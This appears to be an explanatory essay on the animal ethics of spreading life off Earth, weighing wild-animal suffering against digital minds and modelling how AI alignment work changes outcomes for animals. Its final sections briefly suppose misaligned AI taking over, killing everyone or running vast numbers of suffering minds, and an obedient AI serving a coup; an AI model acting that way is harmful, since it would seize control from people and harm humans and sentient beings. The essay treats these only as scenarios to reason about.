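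*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a recent philosophy paper, argues that these works justify uncertainty at best, citing Browning and Veit's own conclusion that the evidence is far too weak. Groff and Graham both declined to guess the balance of good and bad. Graham added that a positive average wouldn't remove the problem, just as people care about human suffering even though they believe most human lives are good.

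### Objections that don't depend on the balance

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that many moral views, not just those that find nature bad on balance, count against creating new biospheres for the sake of the animals in them.

A common reply to anyone who opposes spreading wildlife is that, by the same logic, we should wipe it out on Earth. The paper calls this the "logger argument", after philosophers Tyler John and Jeff Sebo's phrase for the idea that destroying habitats would help wild animals. It responds that conceiving a child you intend to abandon is wrong, but this doesn't mean we should kill orphans. Existing animals usually try to stay alive, and exterminating them might damage our values.

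This should satisfy anyone who thinks killing animals is worse than not creating them. It works less well against a milder version of the argument, because contraception could shrink wild populations on Earth without killing any animal. Someone who opposes new wild animals on Mars may therefore need a further reason to let them multiply here. The paper accepts that its case also counts against planting forests in Antarctica or bringing life to deserts and dead zones in the sea. It leaves open whether the case counts against restoring ecosystems that people have destroyed.

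The paper then argues that creating wild animals isn't acceptable merely because they would feel more pleasure than suffering. One reason is that animals can't consent to being created and have no easy way out. The point about consent is too broad, since no human child consents to being born either. A better comparison is Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Many readers think nobody should build such a city, and among fish the great majority die young, not just one. O'Brien proposes that creators owe their creations a reasonable chance of flourishing, which most children would have and most fish larvae wouldn't.

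The paper also finds the standard too vague, because people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about the total. Some think no amount of pleasure can make up for burning alive. They would reject any planet with wildfires, but they might have to reject human settlements too, since some people would die in agony there.

The paper argues that suffering is likely on new worlds because pain helps animals avoid injury, illness and predators. Natural selection would therefore probably produce something like pain even in an ecosystem that looked nothing like Earth's. The paper adds that punishment guides behaviour better than reward, and that missing a reward is frustrating while avoiding a punishment is hardly enjoyable.

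This is a good reason to expect some suffering on any world where animals evolve, and animals on a terraformed planet would come from Earth anyway. It is much weaker evidence about the amount of suffering. Groff and Ng point out that animals may react more strongly to losses than to gains simply because losses more often threaten survival, so a strong reaction to losses is compatible with their assumption that enjoyment and suffering require equal resources.

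### Could people change their minds later?

According to the paper, a civilisation that waits can still create a new biosphere later, but a biosphere would be hard to undo once created. Its designers would probably also have made the new life as resilient as possible.

The argument that refusing to expand wildlife keeps options open is strong for directed panspermia but weaker for Mars. As one commenter pointed out in a discussion of wildlife in space, it holds only if adding animals is easier than removing them. On Mars, removing them would be easier because they would depend on constant warming.

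However, stopping might not be morally easier. The paper's answer to the logger argument is that killing existing animals is much worse than not creating them. A later generation that agreed could not just turn off the heating, because trillions of animals would freeze or starve. It would have to reduce their numbers gradually through contraception, which would be very hard with insects. So even where stopping is physically simple, only deciding not to start avoids harming animals.

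### The value of a living world

Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems have value as wholes, apart from how their members feel. The paper responds to it briefly, using "meaning" as an example of a value other than welfare and objecting that nobody could measure meaning on the same scale as suffering. The paper also argues that it is presumptuous to say an animal should exist for reasons unrelated to how its life feels. This response is the weakest step in the paper because it treats the question as whether being created is in the animals' interest, while an ecocentrist can say that a forest is worth having even though it is bad for many of its mice.

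Owe (2023), in *Greening the Universe*, rejects both a space "technotopia" and a future devoted only to intelligence and pleasure. Owe starts from the whole living Earth, "a rich and everchanging ecosphere with an extraordinary story to tell". Mautner (2009) values the complex workings of DNA-based life itself. Tomasik explains that Mautner allows that we might favour happy conscious life, if only because it can motivate people to create more life.

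Not all environmental philosophers would support such projects. Holmes Rolston found value in ecosystems, but *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* lists him among those who object to altering other worlds because those worlds may have value as they are.

The best argument for the ecocentric side may come from Earth's history. Even if people learned for certain that suffering has outweighed happiness over the past half-billion years, many would not wish that Earth had stayed lifeless. The distinction between killing and not creating doesn't explain this reaction away, because the question is whether it was good that animals ever existed. If life on Earth was worth the suffering, life on a second planet might be too.

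One answer is that we are not neutral, since we exist only because of that history. Another is that a second biosphere might add less value than the first while its animals suffered just as much. A third answer, suggested by Sivula, who has some sympathy for seeding, is that it could be reckless to create vast amounts of suffering, which we know is bad, for something that is only plausibly good. Someone who values ecosystems highly enough can still reject all three answers.

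A living planet without animals, as described earlier, is a compromise that might satisfy some ecocentrists. It would provide most of what Mautner values, but Owe's rich and changing ecosphere would be harder to achieve without animals.

### Designing ecosystems with less suffering

Settlers could start by choosing species that have few offspring, which Horta and Rozas say typically have better lives. In a stable population, a pair of birds that hatches eight chicks in a lifetime loses six of them, compared with 1,998 for the pair of fish. Settlers could also leave out predators, but hunger or disease would then limit the population unless something else did.

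Contraception could keep populations of large animals nearly stable without most of their young dying. Suppose a pair of deer would naturally have ten fawns, and a programme aims to prevent eight of those births but has a 1% failure rate. The pair then has 2.08 fawns on average, and the population grows by 4% a generation. With the same failure rate, a pair of fish that would naturally have about 2,000 young would have 22, and the population would grow elevenfold unless 20 of them died. Animals that inherited resistance to the contraceptive would leave more descendants, so managers would have to keep changing it.

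Weakening animals' capacity for pain is riskier. Writing about farming, Horta and Rozas warn that people might not notice if the genetic change failed and the animals still suffered. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* adds that suffering probably has several partly independent sources. An animal with less fear might take more risks and injure itself more often. In the wild, as in an evolving simulation, natural selection would probably restore normal pain.

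Managers would also need to know how the animals felt. A strategist at a charity that studies wild-animal welfare expects advanced AI to speed up computer models and remote monitoring sooner than work such as collecting blood samples. If so, AI could soon be good at predicting how many animals would survive but much worse at telling whether they were suffering.

Low-suffering ecosystems therefore seem achievable in a space habitat with a few hundred large animals and no natural soil. Nobody has a credible plan for creating them on an open planet with insects, fish and soil life. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* also doubts that anyone will make the effort, and says that people who expect otherwise should provide evidence.

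### Which conclusions need wild lives to be bad

Someone who has no idea whether wild lives are good or bad can still accept several of the conclusions in this debate.

| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A planet of wild animals is worse than a lifeless one | Wild lives are bad on balance |
| People should wait before seeding or stocking new worlds | The balance is uncertain, and the decision is hard to reverse |
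| A terraformed planet should have plants and microbes but no animals | The balance is uncertain, and people could get most of what they want without animals |
| Nobody should create animals that they can't look after | Creators have a duty of care, whatever the balance |
| Spreading wild ecosystems should not be a priority | Other ways of filling the future with good lives are better |

The moratorium that Soryl and Sandberg propose belongs in the second row. The last row, from *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, holds even for people who think wild lives are happy. Ecocentrists could reject it because they also value things other than good lives.

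The charity strategist feels "pretty clueless" about how good wild lives are, but still opposes spreading them. The strategist compares this to believing that most pet dogs have great lives but hesitating to recommend a dog to someone who doesn't know how to care for it. A critic asked whether the same uncertainty should stop humans from settling space. The strategist replied that people choose to go and animals don't, and that we understand human welfare much better. The reply is convincing for the first settlers, but less so for their children, who wouldn't have chosen to live there.

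Uncertainty gives a reason for caution, but it also reduces estimates of expected harm. Suppose a terraformed planet would be either very bad or equally good for its animals. Someone who thinks it is 60% likely to be bad should count its expected harm as 0.6 − 0.4, a fifth of what someone certain it would be bad would count. At 50% the expected harm is zero, although there is still a 50% chance of a terrible outcome. In the earlier illustration, terraforming adds 3,000 times as many expected animals as Earth has, and the expected harm to those animals would shrink in the same way. It would not shrink for Tomasik, who counts only suffering and so has no happiness to subtract.

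## Whether animals would be a negligible share of sentient beings

Space settlement could create vast numbers of animals and still create far more digital minds. Animals might then be such a small share of sentient beings that they would add little to total suffering. Many longtermists give this as their reason for leaving animals out of their plans. Whether it is a good reason depends mostly on two unknowns, whether computers can feel anything and what the people who control space will want.

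### Rowe's case that animals outweigh people

Abraham Rowe, an animal advocate, argued that without digital minds, animals easily outweigh people. His post was for longtermists who are total utilitarians, meaning that they want the largest possible sum of welfare over the whole future. Rowe doesn't share that view, but he thought it should lead people to think mainly about wild animals.

Rowe made one count of animals that included insects and zooplankton, and another that covered only vertebrates, squid and squid's relatives. He then reduced the numbers to allow for the chance that some of these animals feel nothing, and again for the possibility that their feelings matter less than ours. Even on the smaller count, after both reductions, the number of humans was about half a percent of the animal total. Matching that total would take about 1.6 trillion people, or 160 worlds with ten billion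 people each and no animals.

Rowe admits that he chose his moral weights fairly arbitrarily. He also doubts that less intelligent animals should count for less, because an animal that learns slowly might need stronger pain to learn at all.

Neuron counts look like a more objective way to set the weights. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, MacAskill used them in *What We Owe the Future* and found that humanity outweighs all farmed animals by about 30 to 1. Including wild animals reverses this result. A person has roughly 84 billion neurons, so eight billion people have about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The 10<sup>19</sup> arthropods in Earth's soils would need only about 70 neurons each to match that, and even a roundworm has 300.

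Tse, who estimated how many animals people might farm in space, rejects neuron counts partly because they would make nematode worms more important than people. He adds that babies have more neurons than adults, and that some people barely feel pain, though nobody has traced this to their number of neurons. In a report for Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver found no straightforward evidence for using neuron counts to measure welfare. Neuron counts are even harder to apply to digital minds. A copied brain has a definite number of simulated neurons, but an AI system built in some other way may have nothing that corresponds to a neuron.

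Rowe assumed that animals would stay on Earth and that human numbers would grow slowly. He mentioned digital minds only briefly and doubted they would dominate, though he said he had no strong reasons for this view. Most of his critics disagreed with him on this point.

### How little sunlight falls on planets

The researcher Carl Shulman made the energy argument when asked whether Mars or space habitats would be better for animals. He replied that planets are too small for the choice to matter. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output (1.74 × 10<sup>17</sup> of 3.85 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts), and Mars intercepts about an eighth as much as Earth. Shulman said that treating planets as comparable to the rest of a space civilisation was a much bigger mistake than treating Liechtenstein as comparable to the rest of the world.

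Terraforming planets around other stars wouldn't change this. If people terraformed all of the galaxy's estimated 300 million habitable planets, and each received as much light as Earth, the planets would together intercept about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> watts, a seventh of the Sun's output. A single swarm of solar collectors that captured a third of the Sun's output would have more than twice as much power. This is a serious problem for the view that terraforming is the most important way people could affect animals.

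### Speed, copying and hardiness

Digital minds could run much faster than biological ones. Nerves carry signals at 1 to 120 metres a second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run through billions of cycles. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would have a thousand years of experience in each calendar year, so counting minds could greatly understate how much they feel. But running the same program faster on the same kind of chip increases power use roughly in proportion, so speed alone doesn't produce more experience per unit of energy.

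Digital minds could also multiply quickly, because a computer can copy a program as fast as it can move the data, while an animal has to hatch or be born and then grow. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts to suppose that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning. The median expert thought that, within five years, digital minds might have as much capacity for good and bad experiences as a billion people. Copies could quickly fill the available computers, but the eventual number of digital minds depends on how much power and hardware people give them.

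The hardiness of computers matters more for the long-term total. They could travel to other stars without life support and use energy and materials almost anywhere, while animals would need someone to build them a habitat first.

Designers might also make digital minds that feel much more than animals do. One of Rowe's critics pointed out that evolution shaped animals to reproduce, and that all life on Earth uses less than a hundred-billionth of the Sun's power. If our descendants used even 1% of their resources for minds designed to be happy, those minds could outweigh every animal. The critic also thought most of these experiences would be good, because few people would deliberately create suffering. Another reader replied that people might overlook suffering in useful AI tools, much as they now ignore farmed animals. Caviola and Saad's experts disagreed on whether digital minds would have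 good lives on balance, but leaned slightly towards yes.

### Habitats can use starlight too

Shulman's comparison shows that planets are small, but space habitats could orbit a star in enormous numbers and use much of its light. According to an article in Asterisk, people are close to being able to extend Earth's biosphere "billions of times beyond its current bounds". The Sun's total output is also billions of times the share that reaches Earth. Shulman expected the amount of semi-wild nature per unit of sunlight to be similar on planets and in habitats, within a factor of ten. If he is right, replacing planets with habitats would greatly increase the possible number of animals.

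By the earlier estimates for simulated brains, soil can also support about 300 to 500 times as many small animals per watt as computers with 2024 chips could simulate. Earth has about 57 soil arthropods for every watt of sunlight it intercepts, while those computers would need 5 to 9 watts to simulate one fly.

Suppose a civilisation collects a third of the Sun's output, gives 1% of it to habitats with soil like Earth's, and uses the rest to simulate flies on 2024 chips. The habitats would contain about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> arthropods, three to five times the number of simulated flies. This comparison favours the biological side, because most soil arthropods have simpler brains than flies, and a designer could probably create a sentient program without copying an insect neuron by neuron. Chips will also improve, and if they became a million times more efficient, there would be only three to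 five living arthropods for every million simulated flies.

The result changes again if the civilisation prefers larger digital minds. A simulated person would need as much memory as about five million flies, so even with the million-fold improvement there would be 14 to 28 arthropods for each digital person. Animals would then matter most if every mind counts equally, but digital people would matter most if minds are weighted by their number of neurons. The energy argument can't settle this without assumptions about how large digital minds would be and how much they would matter.

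It also can't show how people would divide the energy. Competition favours computers for the same reason it discourages terraforming, but some powerful people might insist on biological life anyway. A compromise proposed in the ethics literature would preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and devote the rest of the cosmos to whatever has the most moral value. Animals would then get less than a billionth of the Sun's power, unless they turned out to be the best use of the rest.

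### Could computers feel anything?

All of this assumes that computers can be sentient. In Caviola and Saad's early 2025 survey of experts, the median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73% chance that anyone will ever create one, and a 65% chance that someone will do so by 2100.

Many of the experts thought that experience depends on what a brain does rather than what it is made of. One argument is that if a brain's parts were gradually replaced with artificial ones that did the same jobs, the person would keep thinking and acting the same way, so it would be strange if their feelings disappeared at some point. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, is confident for a similar reason. If a program reproduced the exact equations of his brain and received the same signals from the world, it would do everything he does, including saying that it was conscious.

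Sceptics answer that the program could behave like Shah without feeling anything. Experience might require living tissue, or depend on something that no present theory includes. Even if digital minds are possible, they might never exist, because a catastrophe happens first or people decide not to create them.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are important. They also asked only about minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, so the forecasts don't count digital minds as simple as a fly, which might be easier to create.

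Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*.

| | AI researchers | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Average chance that it never will | 29% | 37% |

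The averages for "never" are higher than the medians because some people think it very likely that AI will never have experiences. Neither group is expert in consciousness, so these answers are weak evidence about whether computers can feel. They are better evidence that most informed people aren't confident either way.

In the same survey, 41% of the American adults agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Only 17% of the researchers agreed. Public opposition could lead governments to ban digital minds, but keeping them scarce would require enforcing the ban on every group able to leave, for as long as people continued to expand into space.

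### Two ways to average the scenarios

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that computers can't be sentient, which is between the researchers' median and average for "never". They also think that if computers can be sentient, there is a 10% chance that the rulers of space will allow only biological life. The numbers of beings below are invented, and biological people are too few to affect the results.

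| Scenario | Probability | Animals | Sentient digital minds | Animals' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers can't be sentient | 20% | 10<sup>22</sup> | none | nearly 100% |
| They can, but rulers allow only biological life | 8% | 10<sup>22</sup> | none | nearly 100% |
| They can, and digital minds fill space | 72% | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 1 in 100 million |

Weighted by probability, the shares in the table's last column average 28%, because animals make up nearly all sentient beings in scenarios with a combined probability of 28% and almost none otherwise. Even if the rulers never banned digital minds, the average would still be a fifth.

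The other way is to compare the expected number of each kind of being. The expected numbers are 10<sup>22</sup> animals and 0.72 × 10<sup>30</sup> digital minds, so animals are about 1 in 72 million of the expected total. Both calculations are correct. They differ because averaging the shares treats every scenario as equally large, although the scenario with digital minds contains 100 million times as many beings as the others.

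### Which figure should guide choices?

Someone who wants to help as many sentient beings as possible should compare the expected numbers. Suppose one project would certainly improve the lives of all the animals, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of improving the lives of all the digital minds by the same amount. The first would help 10<sup>22</sup> beings, and the second would help 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> on average, 72 times as many. This is why Shah told Tse that the ratio of digital people to animals is what matters when choosing between actions that help all of one group and actions that help all of the other.

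With these numbers, animals would be more than half of the expected total only if the chance that digital minds fill space and can feel were below 1 in 100 million. Šimčikas reached a similar conclusion without a calculation. He thinks spreading wildlife is among the most important long-term issues only for people who are almost sure that digital minds can't or won't be sentient, unless helping animals is many orders of magnitude easier than helping digital minds. Weighting by neurons would lower the threshold much further if digital minds were the size of human ones, but it wouldn't change the 28% average.

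Šimčikas also thinks there is a reason to act as if digital minds will be sentient, since much more is at stake if they are. He notes that this reasoning becomes suspect at very low probabilities, when a tiny chance of an enormous result can determine every decision. That worry is reasonable if the chance of sentient digital minds is one in a million, but it has little force at 72%.

There are still reasonable grounds for giving animals more than 1/72,000,000 of the effort, even if they are a very small share of expected beings. Some people don't think that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of beings. Others prefer to divide their resources among the views they find plausible, in case the one they favour is wrong. With $100 million to spend, they might give $28 million to animals, whereas allocating it by expected numbers would give animals almost nothing. A problem that few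 people work on may also have cheap solutions left, which can justify some spending even for someone who allocates by expected numbers.

### What else the argument would rule out

Tse finds the case for digital minds compelling but points out that it applies to people too. Even the 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> biological people in Newberry's estimate for the solar system would be outnumbered 50 billion to one by 10<sup>30</sup> digital minds. Anyone who ignores future animals because they would be so few should also ignore the welfare of future biological humans.

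One of Tse's readers accepted this and said most longtermists who expect digital minds to dominate would too. On this view, humanity matters mainly because it will create digital minds. This is a good reason to care about what people do in the next few decades, but not to care more about biological humans in the distant future than about animals. Tse doesn't want anyone to care less about people, so he chose to care more about animals. O'Brien (2024) argues that the basic case for longtermism applies at least as well to animals as to humans.

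Rowe objected that his critics could set animals aside only by relying on scenarios from science fiction, and he thought longtermists should say so openly. He also worried that people could always use the promise of a much larger future to put off helping anyone now. The critic who had described minds designed for happiness replied that each of the claims behind these scenarios had at least a few percent chance of being true, which is too high to ignore. That seems fair, but so does Rowe's request for openness, since many arguments for longtermism mention only future people.

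The line between animals and digital minds may also blur. On the EA Forum, BrianK suggests that digital people might make digital animals suffer, or that people might treat digital minds as badly as they now treat animals. If simulated insects outnumbered simulated people, most digital minds would be animals, and the energy argument would then suggest that animals would be a large share of sentient beings.

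Animals could be a tiny share of sentient beings and still be enormously numerous. The 10<sup>22</sup> animals in the table above are as many as the soils of a thousand Earths contain. If they were the same kinds of animals and lived as soil animals do on Earth, they would suffer as much in about half a million years as Earth's soil animals have in half a billion. That would be an s-risk even if 10<sup>30</sup> happy digital minds lived alongside them.

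## What the risk does to the value of AI safety work

AI safety work mostly tries to make advanced AI do what people intend, so that it doesn't kill them or take over. For most people that is reason enough to support it. The effect on animals is harder to judge, because people could take farms and forests into space only if they kept control of AI. *The real AI nightmare*, a 2024 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that human-aligned AI would be only as good as the people who design it, and that humanity's gains have often come at other sentient beings' expense.

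### When alignment helps animals

A small model shows how the risk of spreading animal suffering changes the value of safety work for animals. Let *p* be the chance that AI is aligned and *a* the chance that an aligned future spreads animal suffering through space. Outcomes count only what happens to animals, and a lifeless universe counts as zero. An aligned future that spreads animal suffering is worth −S, any other aligned future is worth B on average, and a misaligned future is worth −M on average. The expected outcome for animals is then

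V = p × [(1 − a)B − aS] − (1 − p)M

Making alignment slightly more likely changes V at the rate

(1 − a)B − aS + M = (B + M) − a(B + S)

so it helps animals only if *a* is below (B + M) / (B + S).

If B = 10, S = 100 and M = 2, the threshold is 12/110, or about 0.11. Alignment then makes the expected outcome for animals worse if more than about 11% of aligned futures spread animal suffering. These numbers and the probabilities that go with them are invented.

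Now suppose *p* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.05. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (12 − 5.5), or 0.065. Lowering *a* by one point adds 0.01 × 0.7 × 110, or 0.77, about twelve times as much. Lowering *a* adds more because it shifts probability from a future worth −100 to one worth +10, while raising *p* shifts it from a future worth −2 to one worth 4.5 on average.

Lowering *a* by a point may be much harder than raising *p* by a point, though. Going from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of the risk that aligned people spread suffering, while going from 70% to 71% removes only a thirtieth of the risk of misalignment. Cutting each risk by a tenth would gain 0.385 for *a* and 0.195 for *p*, a ratio of only about two.

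The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Threshold for *a* | Raising *p* by one point | Lowering *a* by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | +0.065 | +0.77 |
| S = 10 | 60% | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| S = 1,000 | 1.2% | −0.385 | +7.07 |
| M = 0 | 9% | +0.045 | +0.77 |
| M = 50 | 55% | +0.545 | +0.77 |
| B = 1 | 3% | −0.02 | +0.71 |
| *p* = 0.12 | 11% | +0.065 | +0.13 |
| *a* = 0.15 | 11% | −0.045 | +0.77 |

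Lowering *a* helps in every row, but less when alignment is unlikely, because *a* matters only in aligned futures. Raising *p* helps in some rows and does harm in others, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

### What a misaligned AI would do with animals

In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, the blogger Michael Dickens (2026) treats misaligned AI as neutral for animals, though he thinks it would most likely be an improvement on the present because it would end farming and, by eliminating wild animals, their suffering too. In *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), a discussion thread on the EA Forum, Jim Buhler concluded that safety work can't be credited with a future end to farming, since farming wouldn't survive without people anyway.

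Human extinction would not always wipe out wild animals, however. A pandemic could kill all humans and leave most other species alive. A misaligned AI that had no use for Earth's surface might also leave them alone. They would go on suffering as they do now, with nobody to help them. That harm is small compared with the suffering of wildlife on millions of planets, so it would raise M only a little.

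A misaligned AI could also do far worse. It might settle space itself and simulate evolution to learn about aliens, or run huge numbers of simple minds as part of its work. Dickens accepts that misaligned AI might greatly increase the suffering in the universe and says he doesn't know how to account for it.

One way is to split M into a chance and a size. Suppose a misaligned AI has a chance *m* of causing suffering as bad as S and otherwise leaves nothing that can suffer. Then M = mS, and alignment helps animals if

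(a − m)S < (1 − a)B

In the starting example, M = 2 corresponds to an *m* of 2%. If misaligned AI is at least as likely as aligned AI to cause this much suffering, the left side is zero or negative, and alignment helps animals however large S is. So the case against alignment requires both a real chance that people with aligned AI will spread wildlife and a higher chance of suffering on that scale from them than from misaligned AI.

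A commenter called Jo_ does think so. Jo_ guessed that a rogue AI would have a 0.1% or lower chance of spreading biological animals, and that a human-friendly one would have at least ten times that chance. With *m* at 0.1% and *a* at 1%, alignment harms animals only if S is more than about 110 times B. Jo_ apparently believes it is, since they expect AI that is good for humans to be worse for animals on average. Yet Jo_ added that this "doesn't flip the sign of AI safety work", because the judgment was tentative, digital minds probably matter more, and nobody knows what would otherwise happen to the same planets.

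### Whether people in charge would want nature in space

In *The resource constraints argument*, Dickens sets out the main reason to expect a low *a*. In a finite universe, every planet people give to wildlife is one they can't use for themselves, their families and their friends. People say they love nature, but they have kept turning it into farms and cities, so Dickens doubts that they would set aside much of the universe for it. He adds that nature causes suffering only incidentally, so a future that people deliberately designed for flourishing should contain more good than a wild one contains bad. He doesn't claim that the argument is decisive.

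The argument shows more convincingly that the future would be good overall than that it would be good for animals. If 99.99% of a star's usable energy supported happy people and 0.01% supported habitats with soil like Earth's, the habitats would still hold some 70,000 times as many arthropods as Earth's soils do, by the earlier estimate. Dickens can say that the people's happiness outweighs the arthropods' suffering, but someone counting only animals can't, because B in the model leaves out human happiness. Dickens also assumes that suffering doesn't matter overwhelmingly more than happiness, so the argument isn't meant for people who think it does.

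The evidence from land use is also ambiguous. People cleared forests because they needed food and income, and settlers with a star's energy would need neither. But Jo_ expects them to care less about wildlife, because biodiversity would no longer be useful to them. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, think that animals will stop being economically valuable and that any left after the transition will probably exist for sentimental reasons. They therefore see wild animals as the most likely source of animal suffering, even if there are few compared with people.

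It is also uncertain whose wishes would matter. James Faville, commenting on Dickens's *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (2026), pointed out that someone could use an obedient AI to launch a coup. The AI would be aligned, but *a* would then depend on how much one person or group liked nature, which a public survey couldn't predict.

### The debate week of March 2026

In the EA Forum's debate week, from 23 to 29 March, participants used a slider to show how much they agreed or disagreed with the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". The EA Forum published the final vote as an image, without a count. Steven Rouk, commenting on the image, saw "a bit of a majority" for disagreement. He noticed one cluster of people who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and a gap where people who mostly agreed would have been.

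The vote would be hard to interpret even with exact totals. The original wording said "probably", which the organisers defined as a 70% chance. Dickens, whose own estimate was about 70%, wondered whether that meant he should vote in the exact middle. Peter Wildeford distinguished a causal reading, in which whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals, from a predictive one, in which animals do well in worlds where humans do, for whatever reason. He was less confident that the causal reading was true, and that reading is closer to what people need to know when deciding whether safety work helps animals.

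Several voters argued that technology has made people richer and factory farms larger, and they saw no reason why AGI should be different. Elif Özdemir pointed out that safety researchers don't assume a more capable AI will automatically treat people well, and she saw no better grounds for assuming that more capable people will treat animals well. Erich Grunewald compared animals today with workers early in the industrial revolution, who may have been worse off until better values prevailed. He expects technology to eventually make animal-friendly choices cheaper. That is plausible for meat, where alternatives can improve, but less relevant to wild animals, whose suffering isn't a by-product of making something people want.

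Tristan Katz thought that the answer should focus on wild animals and put the chance of a good outcome at 20%. Katz was pessimistic partly because the comparison was with a world without AGI where concern for animals keeps growing. Locking in today's values looks terrible next to that world, but not so bad if the movement to help wild animals would have failed anyway. The model above instead compares aligned AI with misaligned AI, so someone could share Katz's pessimism about AGI and still think that alignment helps.

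### Why 30% and 70% can both leave the question open

The most detailed case about wild animals came from Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative. He estimated a 30% chance that AGI goes well for animals if it goes well for humans. He expects that the most likely good outcome for humans is an AI with roughly the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. If AGI arrives in the next 5 to 25 years, there may be too little time for those values to improve, and a lock-in could then prevent any improvement.

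He sees two ways animals could do well. People might avoid locking in their present values and go on to care about more kinds of beings. Or animals might benefit by accident, for example because cultivated meat becomes cheaper, or because the wild animals that thrive in the future happen to have better lives.

His 30% doesn't mean that *a* is 70%, because the other 70% includes futures in which nothing changes for animals and nobody leaves Earth. He counts a future as good for humans if they are no worse off than now, but as good for animals only if their lives improve meaningfully and contain more good than bad. If one in ten of the futures in that 70% spread animal suffering through space, *a* would be 7%, and if one in five did, it would be 14%.

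Even 7% could be too high, because his estimate also lowers B. Suppose 30% of aligned futures are worth 10 to animals, 63% are worth nothing and 7% are worth −100. An aligned future is then worth 3 − 7 = −4 on average, which is worse than the −2 of a misaligned one. With these values, *a* would have to be below 5% for alignment to help. The futures worth nothing lower the threshold from 11%, even though they do animals no harm.

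Dickens was more optimistic, but less so than he used to be. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (Dickens, 2026), he writes that he once expected researchers to solve alignment with something like coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. He was fairly confident that people would then want to help all sentient beings. Companies now mostly train AI to follow lists of virtues or users' preferences, and he can't tell how a superintelligence (ASI) trained that way would weigh animals' interests against people's.

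He put an 80% chance on a "deep" solution being good for animals and 50% on today's methods. He then allotted 30% to worlds where people have time for a deep solution, because AI progress slows or they choose not to build superintelligence, and 15% to worlds where today's methods turn out to work. In another 40%, misaligned AI kills everyone. The overall chance that aligned AI is good for animals is

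(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.70

The calculation assumes that people find the deep solution whenever they have time. If they found it only half the time, the result would be 65%. Any weighting of the two kinds of solution gives an answer from 50% to 80%, so the estimate depends mainly on those two guesses.

Dickens also thinks that methods that are more likely to work are more likely to be good for animals, because both require the AI to understand what people value at a deeper level. If so, AI would tend to be good for everyone or bad for everyone. But he thinks most researchers are working on the shallower methods, and if one of those succeeds by luck, humans might do well while animals don't.

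### What a dollar buys

Dickens's cost-effectiveness model compares money spent on alignment in general with money spent on aligning AI to animal welfare in particular. It assumes that a dollar achieves more when the problem is cheaper to solve. Dickens guesses that the animal problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper than alignment itself, and that early spending on it is worth 1 to 10 times as much as it would otherwise be because it attracts other people to the field. The work matters only if researchers solve alignment, which the model puts at 12%, and only if aligned AI wouldn't be good for animals anyway, which he puts at 30%. The averages of his two ranges, about 12 and 4, roughly reproduce the result:

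12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

A dollar therefore buys 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on alignment. Alignment work also helps animals, but only in the 70% of cases where aligned AI is good for them by default. Dividing by 0.7, a dollar spent on the animal problem does about 2.5 times as much for animal welfare as a dollar spent on alignment. The full model gives 2.7, with a 90% interval from 0.34 to 7.9. If early spending attracted nobody else, general alignment work would instead be 1.5 times better for animals.

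Dickens calls the result a close call and says the largest uncertainty is how bad the bad outcome would be. He assumes it is only 1% to 10% as bad as the good outcome is good, because people would design the good future for flourishing but merely neglect animals in the bad one. He says it would also be reasonable to assume 100 times as bad, if the good future were ordinary and the bad one full of wild animals, and that this would make work on animals look much better. It would also make ordinary alignment work harmful to animals, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 100 is −29.3. Alignment work becomes harmful to them once the bad outcome is more than 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good. However, it would be extreme to suppose that every future in the bad 30% is full of wildlife.

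His first choice is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. He already believed that advocating a pause is better than extra alignment research. Since the model doesn't show animal work to be dramatically better than alignment research, he infers that a pause is probably better than both, though he acknowledges that this is weak support. On Liedholm's view, a pause would also give people's values more time to improve before AGI, which might both raise *p* and lower *a*.

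Both comparisons assume that somebody knows how to lower *a*, which Lizka and West doubt. After a two-day review, they recommended counting the long-run effects of most animal projects as roughly zero unless someone can give a specific reason to expect them to last. They argue that high stakes don't justify acting on a small chance of success, because in a world transformed by AI, an attempt to help could just as easily do harm. On that view, a one-point cut in *a* would be very valuable, but nobody knows how to achieve one yet. The closest they come to describing a way is guarding against laws or treaties that oblige people to continue historical practices. They hadn't found a concrete opportunity to do this, but thought people should look for one.

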